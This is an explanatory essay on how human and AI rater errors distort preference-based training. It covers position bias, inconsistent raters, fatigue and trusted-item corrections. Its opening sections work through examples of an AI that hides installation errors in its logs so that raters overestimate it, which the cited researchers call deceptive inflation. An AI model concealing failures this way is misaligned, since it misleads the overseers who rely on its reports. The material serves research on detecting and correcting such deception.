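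Training also changes what a silent log means. An AI that always attempts the installation and hides its errors never stops early, so every silent log conceals a failure. A rater who knew this would value such logs at −5 and hiding at 3.0. Lang and colleagues prove that a rater who knows exactly how the AI behaves, and reasons perfectly from that knowledge, judges it correctly on average. They consider such a rater unrealistic, and the AI's behaviour keeps changing during training.

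### Showing off to a suspicious rater

Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. Suppose only 10% of attempts succeed, so the AI should stop after the drivers, and the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure.

| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% succeed | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% succeed | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
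| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the suspicious rater, training favours an open attempt that will probably fail, because stopping looks like a cover-up. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the AI gives up real value to avoid being underrated. They call the hiding in the first case deceptive inflation. By their definition, the rater must overestimate the AI more and the AI must look better, but it need not intend to deceive.

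In another of their examples, no level of trust leads to the right behaviour. The AI has installed Python and can add NumPy, a numerical package. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and half of all attempts succeed. The log normally records only errors, so an empty log means either success or no attempt. The AI can switch on a verbose log that proves success, but the clutter then subtracts 1 point for the rater. On average, an attempt with the normal log scores 2 points more than stopping, and one with the verbose log scores 1.5 more.

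Let t be the probability the rater assigns to silence meaning success. Stopping without doing anything then appears to be worth 5t, because the rater gives the AI credit for work it may not have done. The verbose log appears to be worth 1.5, so training favours stopping if t is above 30% and the verbose log if t is lower. Training never favours the quiet attempt, because it also earns at most 5t and risks a visible failure.

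Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two failures must occur whenever training favours a worse AI over the best one, provided that each history always produces the same observation. For any AI,

apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The AI that training favours looks at least as good to raters as the best AI, but it is worse. Raters must therefore either overestimate it more than they do the best AI or underestimate it less.

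In simulations of the two examples, training switched from one behaviour to another at the points predicted by the formulas, except in four NumPy cases. This checks the algebra but doesn't test how real raters behave. For evidence of deceptive behaviour in language models, Lang and colleagues cite other experiments, some of which used human raters with limited time.

### Correcting for known beliefs

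A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can fix the problem in the NumPy example. If t is 10%, the rater scores a silent log 0.5 points above the true value of stopping. The developer can work out that true value from ratings of other logs, because a history's value is the sum of the values of its steps. Dividing 0.5 by 10% recovers the 5 points for a quiet success, and training then favours the quiet attempt. This correction resembles the one for machine-flipped labels, but uses the rater's beliefs instead of the flip rate.

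It doesn't always work. Feedback reveals only the rater's average over the histories that fit each observation, so any change in values that leaves all those averages alone is invisible. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B contains every change in the values of histories that leaves the rater's averages the same, and im Γ contains every change in those values that could come from changing the rewards of individual steps. If zero is the only change in both, unlimited feedback determines every history's value, up to a constant added to all of them.

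The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the developer can learn from the feedback only that their rewards average 10. Both rewards could be 10, but success could also be worth 0 with messages on and 20 with messages off. Under the second pair of rewards, hiding errors seems to be worth 8 points and showing them −1.5. Even a developer with a perfect model of the rater could therefore train an AI to hide its errors.

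In Lang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training failed in all four settings, and training with the correct belief model found the best behaviour in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the data were still ambiguous. The learner had access to the simulated rater's exact choice probabilities, so the experiments test the principle under ideal conditions.

Taking the rater's beliefs into account can even make the result worse. Suppose options A and B look identical to the rater and are worth 1 point each, while C looks different and is worth 2. Ordinary training gives A and B their shared average of 1 and correctly chooses C. A learner given the rater's belief that A and B are equally likely can also fit the feedback with values of 5 and −3, which average 1, and would then choose A. The learner needs a rule for choosing cautiously among the possible values,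 which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

With ordinary training, sometimes no way of rating leads the AI to the best choice. Suppose C is the best choice but looks the same as B to the rater, and an attempt at C occasionally ends in A, which looks different. If the rater scores the appearance of B and C above A, training favours B, because B produces that appearance every time. If the rater scores it below A, training favours A. To get the AI to choose C, the developer has to change what the rater sees or how the AI learns from the ratings.

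When there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small error in the belief model causes at most a proportionate error in the inferred values, though the constant of proportionality can be large. In the NumPy example, if t is 10% but the developer assumes 20%, the developer infers that a quiet success is worth 2.5 points instead of 5. A verbose success is visibly worth 4, so training favors the verbose log again. The same happens for any assumed belief above 12.5%.

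### Belief models that cover the true one

Nobody can write down a rater's probabilities for every possible history of a complex task, and raters don't think in those terms. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that a rater thinks in features. For a piece of code, these might be security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The rater gives each feature a weight, and a belief model specifies how strongly each feature is present and how strongly the rater believes it to be present.

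Suppose a rater overlooks a security flaw in a program and scores it 2 for validity alone. If the rater never recognises a flaw in any program, the developer cannot infer the weight on flaws from the feedback, and the inferred values may even reward them. But if the rater notices the flaw in a similar program and scores it −3, the difference implies a weight of −5. A developer who knows that the rater missed the first flaw can then correct that score from 2 to −3. This works even when some judgements are wrong, provided the developer knows what the rater believed in each case.

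Lang and Forré then relax the requirement that the developer know the true belief model. The developer can instead use a richer model that covers it. This means that for every set of weights in the true model, some set of weights in the richer model gives the same value to every history and the same feedback on every observation. If the richer model is also complete, meaning that the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the values of histories, any set of its weights that reproduces the feedback gives the correct values.

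A model that covers the true one is at least as ambiguous, so covering can conflict with completeness. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand and a button occupy squares in a two-by-two grid, and the rater watches from below without seeing how high either is. Only button presses can earn reward. A model in which the reward depends on the exact positions covers the true model, but adding 1 to the reward for a press in one position and subtracting 1 in the mirror-image position would leave the feedback unchanged. Assuming that rotations and reflections of the grid don't affect the reward removes this ambiguity. The model still covers the true one because this rater doesn't care about orientation.

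Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model as the features. A developer might then obtain the rater's beliefs by prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator. This works only if the rater's features are linear combinations of the model's, and if the prompted model also misses whatever the rater misses. The second condition, which they call the most speculative part of the proposal, can fail because a model can imitate a rater's mistaken verdict while still representing the flaw internally. The model then no longer covers the rater's beliefs. The guarantee also assumes exact covering, and the paper is theoretical.

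### How wrong the rater model may be

Hong and colleagues illustrate how the adversarial biases in their theorem can ruin an inference from people's actions. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The learner assumes the person follows this preference with some noise, sees them pick 1, and infers that they like high numbers. The person actually likes low numbers, but is a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around 1.

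If that interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the person chooses from it less than once in a thousand choices, so the assumed model is almost right about their behaviour. The inference fails because the dataset contains only that rare choice. A representative sample would reveal the preference for low numbers. The theorem also requires a continuous range of actions, so it does not directly apply to preference labels, which have only two values.

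The reassuring half of their work can be derived in a few lines if data are unlimited. Let D be the model error, measured as the average log-likelihood lost by predicting the person's choices from the assumed model, at the true reward, instead of from their actual probabilities. No model can predict the choices better than those probabilities, so the learner's best fit gains at most D over the true reward. If the log-likelihood curves downwards by at least c everywhere, moving from the best fit to the true reward loses at least c/2 times the squared distance between them. Therefore

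squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) · D.

For a single pair under the Bradley–Terry model, c is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward gap allowed. In the earlier case, 80% of considered judgements favour A, random flips reduce this to 65%, and the developer assumes no flips, so D is 0.061. If the largest allowed gap is the true lead of 1.39, c is 0.16 and the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.87. The actual error is 0.77, so the guarantee is correct and fairly tight. But 0.87 is more than half the true lead, and the developer cannot calculate D without knowing how raters err.

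The curvature condition fails when the same action is best for two separate ranges of the reward. In Hong and colleagues' navigation example, going up is best if the unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up therefore doesn't show whether the reward is low or high.

They also bound D for particular biases, such as false beliefs about how the world responds to actions or too little concern for the future. These bounds can be very loose. For a task with five possible moves, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound on D is 75,000 times the error in the person's beliefs.

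Their simulations went much better than that. In every test, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred reward. In three grid worlds, the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from simulated people who either underestimated how often a move would go astray or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, it had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly.

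For the human test, ten people played the landing game. They tended to allow too little for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the pooled flights and treated it as the true human. They moved the learner's model of the human step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation, and the error in the inferred position fell as the model got closer to it.

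This result is encouraging for biases that nobody designed to defeat the learner. But the learner inferred only a single number, and the final model was correct by construction, whereas a developer improving a model of real raters doesn't know which changes would make it more accurate. The test also used demonstrations, so we can't tell from it how sensitive reward models are to errors about what raters believe.

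### Goals and mistakes with the same behaviour

A developer who tries to learn the raters' goals and errors together still needs assumptions, because behaviour alone cannot separate the two. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in 2018 in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. Someone who always takes the left-hand path may want to go left and plan well, may want to go right and get every decision backwards, or may want nothing and go left out of habit. All three explanations predict the same action in every situation, so further observation cannot distinguish them. For preference labels, the usual assumption that the flip rate is below one half rules out only the backwards explanation.

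Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because we have no reason to expect the realistic explanation to be the simplest. A realistic explanation has to describe both the person's goals and their biases. Adding a short instruction to treat whatever the person does as exactly what they want produces another explanation that predicts the same behaviour. This second explanation is at most slightly longer, and it may have a much shorter equivalent because it doesn't need to separate goals from biases.

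A developer can avoid this problem by assuming something that does not come from the raters' behaviour, such as that raters are usually right on easy questions, that they mean what they say when they call a choice a mistake, or that certain answers are correct. Lang and colleagues cite the 2018 result to make the same point, and their own analysis avoids the problem by taking the rater's decision rule and beliefs as known. Such assumptions may be very reasonable, but if one of them is wrong, better predictions of the raters' choices will not reveal it.

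### Rewards that may be corrupt anywhere

Tom Everitt and colleagues found a related limit in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Their AI sees a reward in each state of the world, but in some states that reward is not the true one. A rater who gives a silent log a good score creates this kind of corruption.

Suppose the AI must divide its time between two states that both show a reward of 1. In one possible world, the first state is really worth 1 and the second is worth 0. In another, the values are reversed. An AI that spends a share x of its time in the first state loses 1 − x in the first world and x in the second, so it loses at least one half in one of them. The worst possible behaviour loses 1. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any pattern of rewards and corruption is possible, every strategy has a worst-case loss at least half as large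 as that of the worst strategy. More experience doesn't help, because the AI always sees the same rewards in both worlds.

One solution is to get information about a state from somewhere other than that state. If a rater watching from a second camera can judge whether the robot hand grasped the ball, the developer no longer depends on the misleading view. This works only if enough of the other sources are reliable, and it fails if the sources share a blind spot.

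Another solution is to optimise less. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible actions are worthless but look better than all the others. An AI that picks the best-looking action will always get a worthless one. Picking at random from the 100 best-looking actions reduces the chance of this to 10%, though the AI may then miss the best genuine action. This method works only if the number of corrupt actions is limited and enough of the other actions are good.

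For raters who see only part of the AI's work, Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on partial views with a smaller number based on full records. How much this helps depends on how the developer uses the full records. In the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, a hidden failure scores −5 when the rater sees the full record and −2 otherwise. If the developer averages the two kinds of rating, raters would need full records for more than two thirds of the hidden failures before openness scored higher. If the developer instead uses the full records to learn what usually happened when a log is silent, a much smaller sample could be enough to correct all the other ratings. The developer would have to repeat the check as training changed the AI's behaviour.

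## Repeated questions and swapped order in real rating data

A developer can detect some rating errors without a model of what raters believe. If the ratings change with a detail that should make no difference, such as which response appears first, the ratings contain an error. Developers control many such details, so they can randomize them with known probabilities even when nobody has a model of the error.

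### Random order and position bias

Suppose raters treat the response on the left as if it had 1 extra point of reward, and response A's true reward is 0.4 higher than B's. Unbiased raters would choose A σ(0.4) = 60% of the time. If A always appears on the right, the biased raters choose it σ(0.4 − 1) = 35% of the time, and extra labels make the developer more confident that B is better. If the order is random, A appears on the left in half of the comparisons and wins σ(0.4 + 1) = 80% of those, so it wins 58% overall.

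Random order restores the direction of the preference for any size of bias. With a true lead of r and a bias of b, the recorded preference for A is

½[σ(r + b) + σ(r − b)].

At r = 0, the two terms in brackets add to 1, so raters split evenly. Both terms rise with r, so the better response always gets the majority. But the preference looks weaker, since 58% implies a lead of 0.32 instead of 0.4. Small leads shrink to 4σ(b)[1 − σ(b)] times their true size, which is 0.79 times for a bias of 1 and 0.18 times for a bias of 3.

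A developer who records the order can recover the full lead. In the example, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.4 when it is on the left and −0.6 when it is on the right. Their average is 0.4, the true lead, and half their difference is 1, the bias. The developer can make the same correction in a reward model by adding a position term to the Bradley–Terry margin. This assumes the bias is equally strong for every pair and rater.

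Real raters show order effects. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read pairs of chatbot responses and another listen to them, one response after the other. Both groups scored the second response about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. The paper recommends numerical scores on the grounds that a two-way choice cannot be adjusted for order afterwards. That is true of a single choice, but the calculation above still works when there are many choices and a record of the order.

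Varying the order also makes individual raters disagree more than fixing it does. In the example, two raters would choose the same response 52% of the time without position bias and 51% under random order. They would agree 68% of the time if A always appeared on the left and 54% if it always appeared on the right. A developer who picked the layout with the highest agreement would therefore pick a fixed order, even though it can reverse the preference.

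Another test is to show the same judge the same pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) did this with four AI judges and 1,200 pairs per judge. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts.

Random error can also cause reversals. On a pair as close as the one in the example, a judge with no position bias would choose the same side twice 48% of the time, with 24% on the left and 24% on the right. With a bias of 1, the judge would choose the left twice 52% of the time and the right twice 7% of the time. The imbalance between the sides is much better evidence of position bias than the total number of reversals.

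Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed such an imbalance in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), choosing the second response more than 60% of the time although the order was random. People chose it almost exactly 50% of the time, but the researchers probably shuffled the pairs after people had voted, which would produce an even split however biased the people were.

Removing position bias doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order in which AI judges saw the scores on a five-point scale. Balancing the order brought the judges detectably closer to human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, mostly those with strongly biased judges. The other four were inconclusive.

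### Biases that belong to the response

Randomizing the order of responses works against position bias because a developer can move a response without changing it. Length, tone and agreement with the user are part of the response, so swapping the order doesn't remove raters' bias toward them. For example, if raters give 1 extra point to the longer response and B is longer, A wins 35% of the time whichever side of the screen it is on.

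PRISM is a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, in which the participants rated the models' responses on a slider. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of them back for *PRISM-X* to compare four models, with names hidden and positions randomised. Participants preferred the models that the researchers had fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, which were also wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers worry that people reward these traits in a short test even though the traits may do harm over time. Randomising the positions could not separate the appeal of these traits from the quality of the answers.

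A developer can control some of these traits by changing the responses. When collecting the original dataset, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues told the models to use no more than 50 words, partly so that length would not influence the ratings (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). A developer could also write a short and a long version of each answer and choose between them at random, although it is hard to lengthen an answer without adding anything useful or harmful. If raters share a false belief, the developer has no comparable trait to randomise, because the raters object to the correct content itself.

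### Repeated ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues, whose work on non-attitudes was discussed earlier, looked for items that the same person had rated more than once. They used two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues paired items with similar wording and called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Both figures should be interpreted cautiously. More than half of the PluriHarms pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of a child at risk. Among pairs the researchers judged equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

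For PRISM, an appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold. There are probably so many pairs because PRISM users saw several responses to each prompt. If so, many of the "inconsistencies" are different scores for different responses, which is what the users were supposed to provide.

The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which a PRISM user scored the same response to the same prompt twice, with the scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the person probably had no opinion. Most of the 25 involved greetings, thanks or simple facts. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart gave nearly unrelated answers on several issues. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative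 or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Another 14 cases looked like opinions formed on the spot. One user scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The user may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. Users may also have given some of the inconsistent scores at the same time, not on separate occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, users saw two responses from the same model, which could easily have produced the same short greeting twice. A user who felt obliged to pick a winner might have scored identical texts differently.

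### Wording that shifts everyone and wording that does not

Two of the equivalent pairs in PluriHarms show the difference between random and systematic error. One pair has two wordings of a question about how to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and the other has two wordings of a question about how to find weaknesses in an app.

| Prompt pair | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 points | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording |
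|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |
| App security | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |

Individual raters were about equally unstable on the app and the reactor. For the app, their changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so the average of many raters barely depends on the wording. For the reactor, their changes tended to go in the same direction, and the average fell by 15 points. The reactor prompts may not have been quite equivalent, since only one researcher judged them, but the same comparison would work for any pair of wordings a developer considers interchangeable.

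### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues found only three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, too few to score each rater's consistency. They therefore grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size.

The random sets came from the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference.

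The 13-point gap mentioned earlier is between two halves of the raters split by this ratio, with the less consistent half being more permissive. Removing that half would raise the overall average by only about half the gap, or 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract describes the full gap as the shift caused by filtering out inconsistent raters.

The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The simulation drew panels of five raters and counted a score above 50 as harmful. Keeping only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The published figure presumably comes from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Only the first comparison removes the inconsistent raters, so the effect of removing them is closer to 11%.

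Even 11% is probably higher than the rate for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. About 64% of the prompts came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm, where a small shift can change the verdict. Removing a random half of the raters would flip some of these verdicts too.

A more serious problem is that the ratio may penalise careful raters. Suppose two people rate a question about the warning signs of self-harm, a request for methods of self-harm, a question about budgeting and a request for help with fraud. The first person reacts to the topic and scores them 90, 90, 10 and 10, while the second reacts to the request and scores them 10, 90, 10 and 90. The first person's scores look perfectly consistent because they don't vary within a theme, but the second person's vary as much within a theme as they do overall.

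PluriHarms contains mild and severe requests on the same themes, so this could happen often. It might also explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, if they tended to condemn any prompt on an alarming topic. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it by selecting raters on those traits.

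### Designing a repeat test

A developer can avoid most of these problems by planning the repeats in advance. Suppose a rater has a settled answer to every comparison but departs from it with probability η, independently each time. Two answers to the same question match if the rater gives the settled answer both times or departs from it both times, so

repeat agreement = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

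If 82% of repeated answers match, η is 10%. A rater who chooses at random has η = 50% and gives matching answers half the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15–20 repeats per rater. Repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost. Twenty repeats can expose someone who answers at random, but they are too few to rank ordinary raters, because an observed agreement of 82% has a standard error of almost nine percentage points. Pooling the repeats of 100 such raters reduces the standard error to less than one point. Raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

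A developer could use this η in the correction for random flips. The correction would recover the raters' settled answers, including any consistent mistakes.

### Reliability by number of raters

Another way to measure random error is to ask several people the same question. Suppose each rating is the sum of a value that all raters share for that response and an independent error of the rater's own. Choose units so that the variance of a single rating is 1, and let ρ be the part that comes from the shared value. Then ρ is also the correlation between two raters. Averaging k ratings leaves the shared value unchanged and divides the variance of the errors, 1 − ρ, by k. The share of the average's variance that comes from the shared value is its reliability:

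ρ/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] = kρ/[1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Broukhim and colleagues estimated ρ using ratings from 94 people, who rated pairs of responses to 100 prompts from PRISM. The estimate was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The table applies the formula to these values. The last column assumes that one third of the shared variance in the text ratings comes from a bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for long answers.

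| Raters | Reliability, text | Reliability, audio | Share of variance due to quality, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

By convention, a reliability of 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good, so three or four raters are enough for moderate reliability and about nine for roughly good reliability. Labels from a single rater per item are very noisy, but a reward model can still learn from them because it averages over many similar items.

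The formula covers only independent error. A bias that all raters share is part of the shared value, so it raises ρ and makes the ratings look more reliable. In the earlier formula for panels of judges, correlation between judges came from their common bias and reduced the benefit of adding judges, but here it counts as signal. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the correlation comes from signal or common bias.

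Raters in this study preferred longer responses in both formats, but more strongly in text than in audio. When the researchers averaged about nine ratings per response in each format, the text and audio ratings favored the same response for only 53 of 100 prompts. Agreement was higher when one response was clearly ahead, so close pairs explain some of the discrepancy. But the format also changed preferences by different amounts on different prompts. Good agreement within one format therefore doesn't mean that raters would make the same choice in another.

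### Consistent ratings of the wrong thing

A rater can give the same answer every time a question is repeated and still be judging something other than what the developer wants judged. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

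Strict instructions can make raters agree without making their ratings correct. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a study of television violence whose researchers concentrated on getting their raters to agree. The raters did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur clips, in the same category of violence as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification few viewers would have agreed with.

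To find such problems, a developer can ask raters to explain their choices, or test whether groups that otherwise judge alike answer particular items differently. Splitting "helpful" into accuracy, completeness and clarity may also leave less room for interpretation. But rules that are too precise can replace the concept that mattered with one that is easier to apply, as the television study shows.

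### Fatigue and stress

The tests so far treat a rater's habits as fixed, but those habits may change during a shift or over months of work. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that prolonged strain could change which responses raters prefer, and that distressed raters may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical advice.

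If a share f of labels comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their preference for comforting answers by δ, the overall preference rises by fδ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53–47, and the reward model gives comforting answers a lead of 0.12. Training could then amplify this lead, as it does for sycophancy. Averaging does not remove the shift, even if raters work independently. Shared working conditions might also correlate their errors, which would make the shift harder to measure without changing its size.

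These numbers are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who have worked with disturbing material under heavy quotas and with little support. They have no direct evidence that preference raters changed their judgements in this way. Their most direct prediction is that raters who have seen more distressing content more strongly prefer validating answers. Testing this would require data that only AI companies and their contractors hold. The other predictions concern the behaviour of trained models, which could be unusually warm for many other reasons, including deliberate design.

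Measurements of ordinary fatigue are also scarce. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which models tired annotators, found no values in its sources for the effect of fatigue on particular tasks, so it simulated the effect. Kraus and Kroll recommend short tasks because long ones cause more errors, but they do not measure the effect.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of change over a long project. Three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, over about ten weeks. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

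Fatigue is one explanation. The researchers take longer runs of the same label as a sign that two of the students were labeling with little thought. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9. But given how common each label was in the final dataset, a careful rater working through shuffled tweets would average runs of about 1.6 labels. The late runs are only slightly longer, and a somewhat different mix of tweets could account for them.

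Timing was a much stronger predictor of agreement. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. The gaps between students' labels were wider in later batches, partly because of tests and deadlines. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but students who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and talking. If so, some of the early agreement was not independent, and the later decline overstates the loss of quality. The students also worked faster as the project went on, but speed did not predict agreement.

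Broukhim and colleagues found no change in average scores over a session of 20 comparisons, although raters sped up. They conclude that people became more efficient and that sessions of up to an hour are viable, though the sessions in the study took roughly 26 minutes for text and 45 for audio. A stable average is weak evidence of stable quality, because a tired rater who gives every response a score near 75 would leave the average unchanged. A better test would compare the early and late parts of the session on how well raters agree with each other, or how often they give the same answer to a repeated question.

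Public preference data rarely permit even that. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably include rater identities. They usually lack records of breaks, workload, earlier assignments and exposure to disturbing content. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because people are seldom asked about the same response twice in more widely used datasets. Abdulmumin and colleagues released the time of every label, so others can check their explanation.

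A developer who collects new data can study short-term fatigue by randomising when each item appears in a shift. Early and late items are then equally difficult on average, so a systematic difference in the labels must come from the raters. The developer would need about 4,400 independent labels from each end of the shift to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point change in how often raters choose the more comforting answer. The effects of months of stress are harder to study, because it would be wrong to assign people to distressing work at random to measure how it affects their judgement. Employers could instead use existing records to compare raters' choices before and after changes in workload or support.

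## Estimating the error rates of real raters

Asking raters the same question more than once shows how often they depart from their usual answers, but not how often those usual answers are wrong. To measure that, a developer needs either some items with known answers or an assumption about how different raters' mistakes are related.

### Trusted items

Suppose raters look at a model's outputs and flag the bad ones. Trusted items are outputs whose correct verdict the developer knows independently, perhaps because an expert spent hours checking them. If the developer mixes these items unmarked into the raters' ordinary work, it can estimate two rates from their answers. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad outputs that raters flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that they flag.

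If a share p of all outputs is bad, the flagged share is q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p), which gives

p = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

If raters with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.05 flag 12% of outputs, the estimated share of bad outputs is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.05), or about 9.3%. Machine flips are the special case in which the TPR is 1 − η and the FPR is η. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges.

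The developer has to estimate the two rates that the formula treats as known. With 100 good and 100 bad trusted items and 10,000 rated outputs, the 95% interval around 9.3% runs from about 4% to 15%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the FPR, because most outputs are good. An error of one percentage point in the FPR moves the estimate by 1.2 points, compared with 0.12 for the TPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore adapts the mix of trusted items to the data. In this example, the best mix of 200 would be about 32 bad outputs and 168 good ones, which would narrow the interval from ±5.3 points to ±4.4.

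Very small trusted sets can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct the results of an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, only three of the titles in the trusted set did not exist, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

### A test that allows for uncertain error rates

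*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a tolerated rate t. In the paper, an AI judge gives the cheap verdicts and people give the trusted ones, but the same mathematics applies to ordinary raters whom experts have checked.

A model that fails at exactly the tolerated rate would have a flagged share of t′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·t. The model passes only if its flagged share is below t′ by at least

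1.645 · √[t′(1 − t′)/n + t²·TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − t)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀],

where n is the number of rated outputs, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of bad and good trusted items. The last two terms under the root allow for error in the estimated TPR and FPR. The factor 1.645 sets the chance of passing an unacceptable model at about 5%.

For a tolerated rate of 15%, t′ is 16.25%. With 10,000 rated outputs and 100 trusted items of each kind, the margin is 3.3 points, so a model with 12% of its outputs flagged passes. With only 25 of each, the margin grows to 6.4 points and the same model fails. If the developer knew the rater's two error rates exactly, the margin would be only 0.6 points. Feng and colleagues call the loss from having to estimate these rates the oracle gap.

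They prove that the chance of passing an unacceptable model is at most 5% plus terms that shrink with 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀. They describe this as a finite-sample guarantee, but the theorem doesn't give the constants for those terms. With 100 bad trusted items, 1/√m₁ is 0.1, so we can't tell from the theorem alone whether 100 is enough. Their experiments are more reassuring. The rate of wrongly passed models stayed at about 5% in tests on small classifiers of abusive comments and a seven-billion-parameter chatbot, with Llama models as judges.

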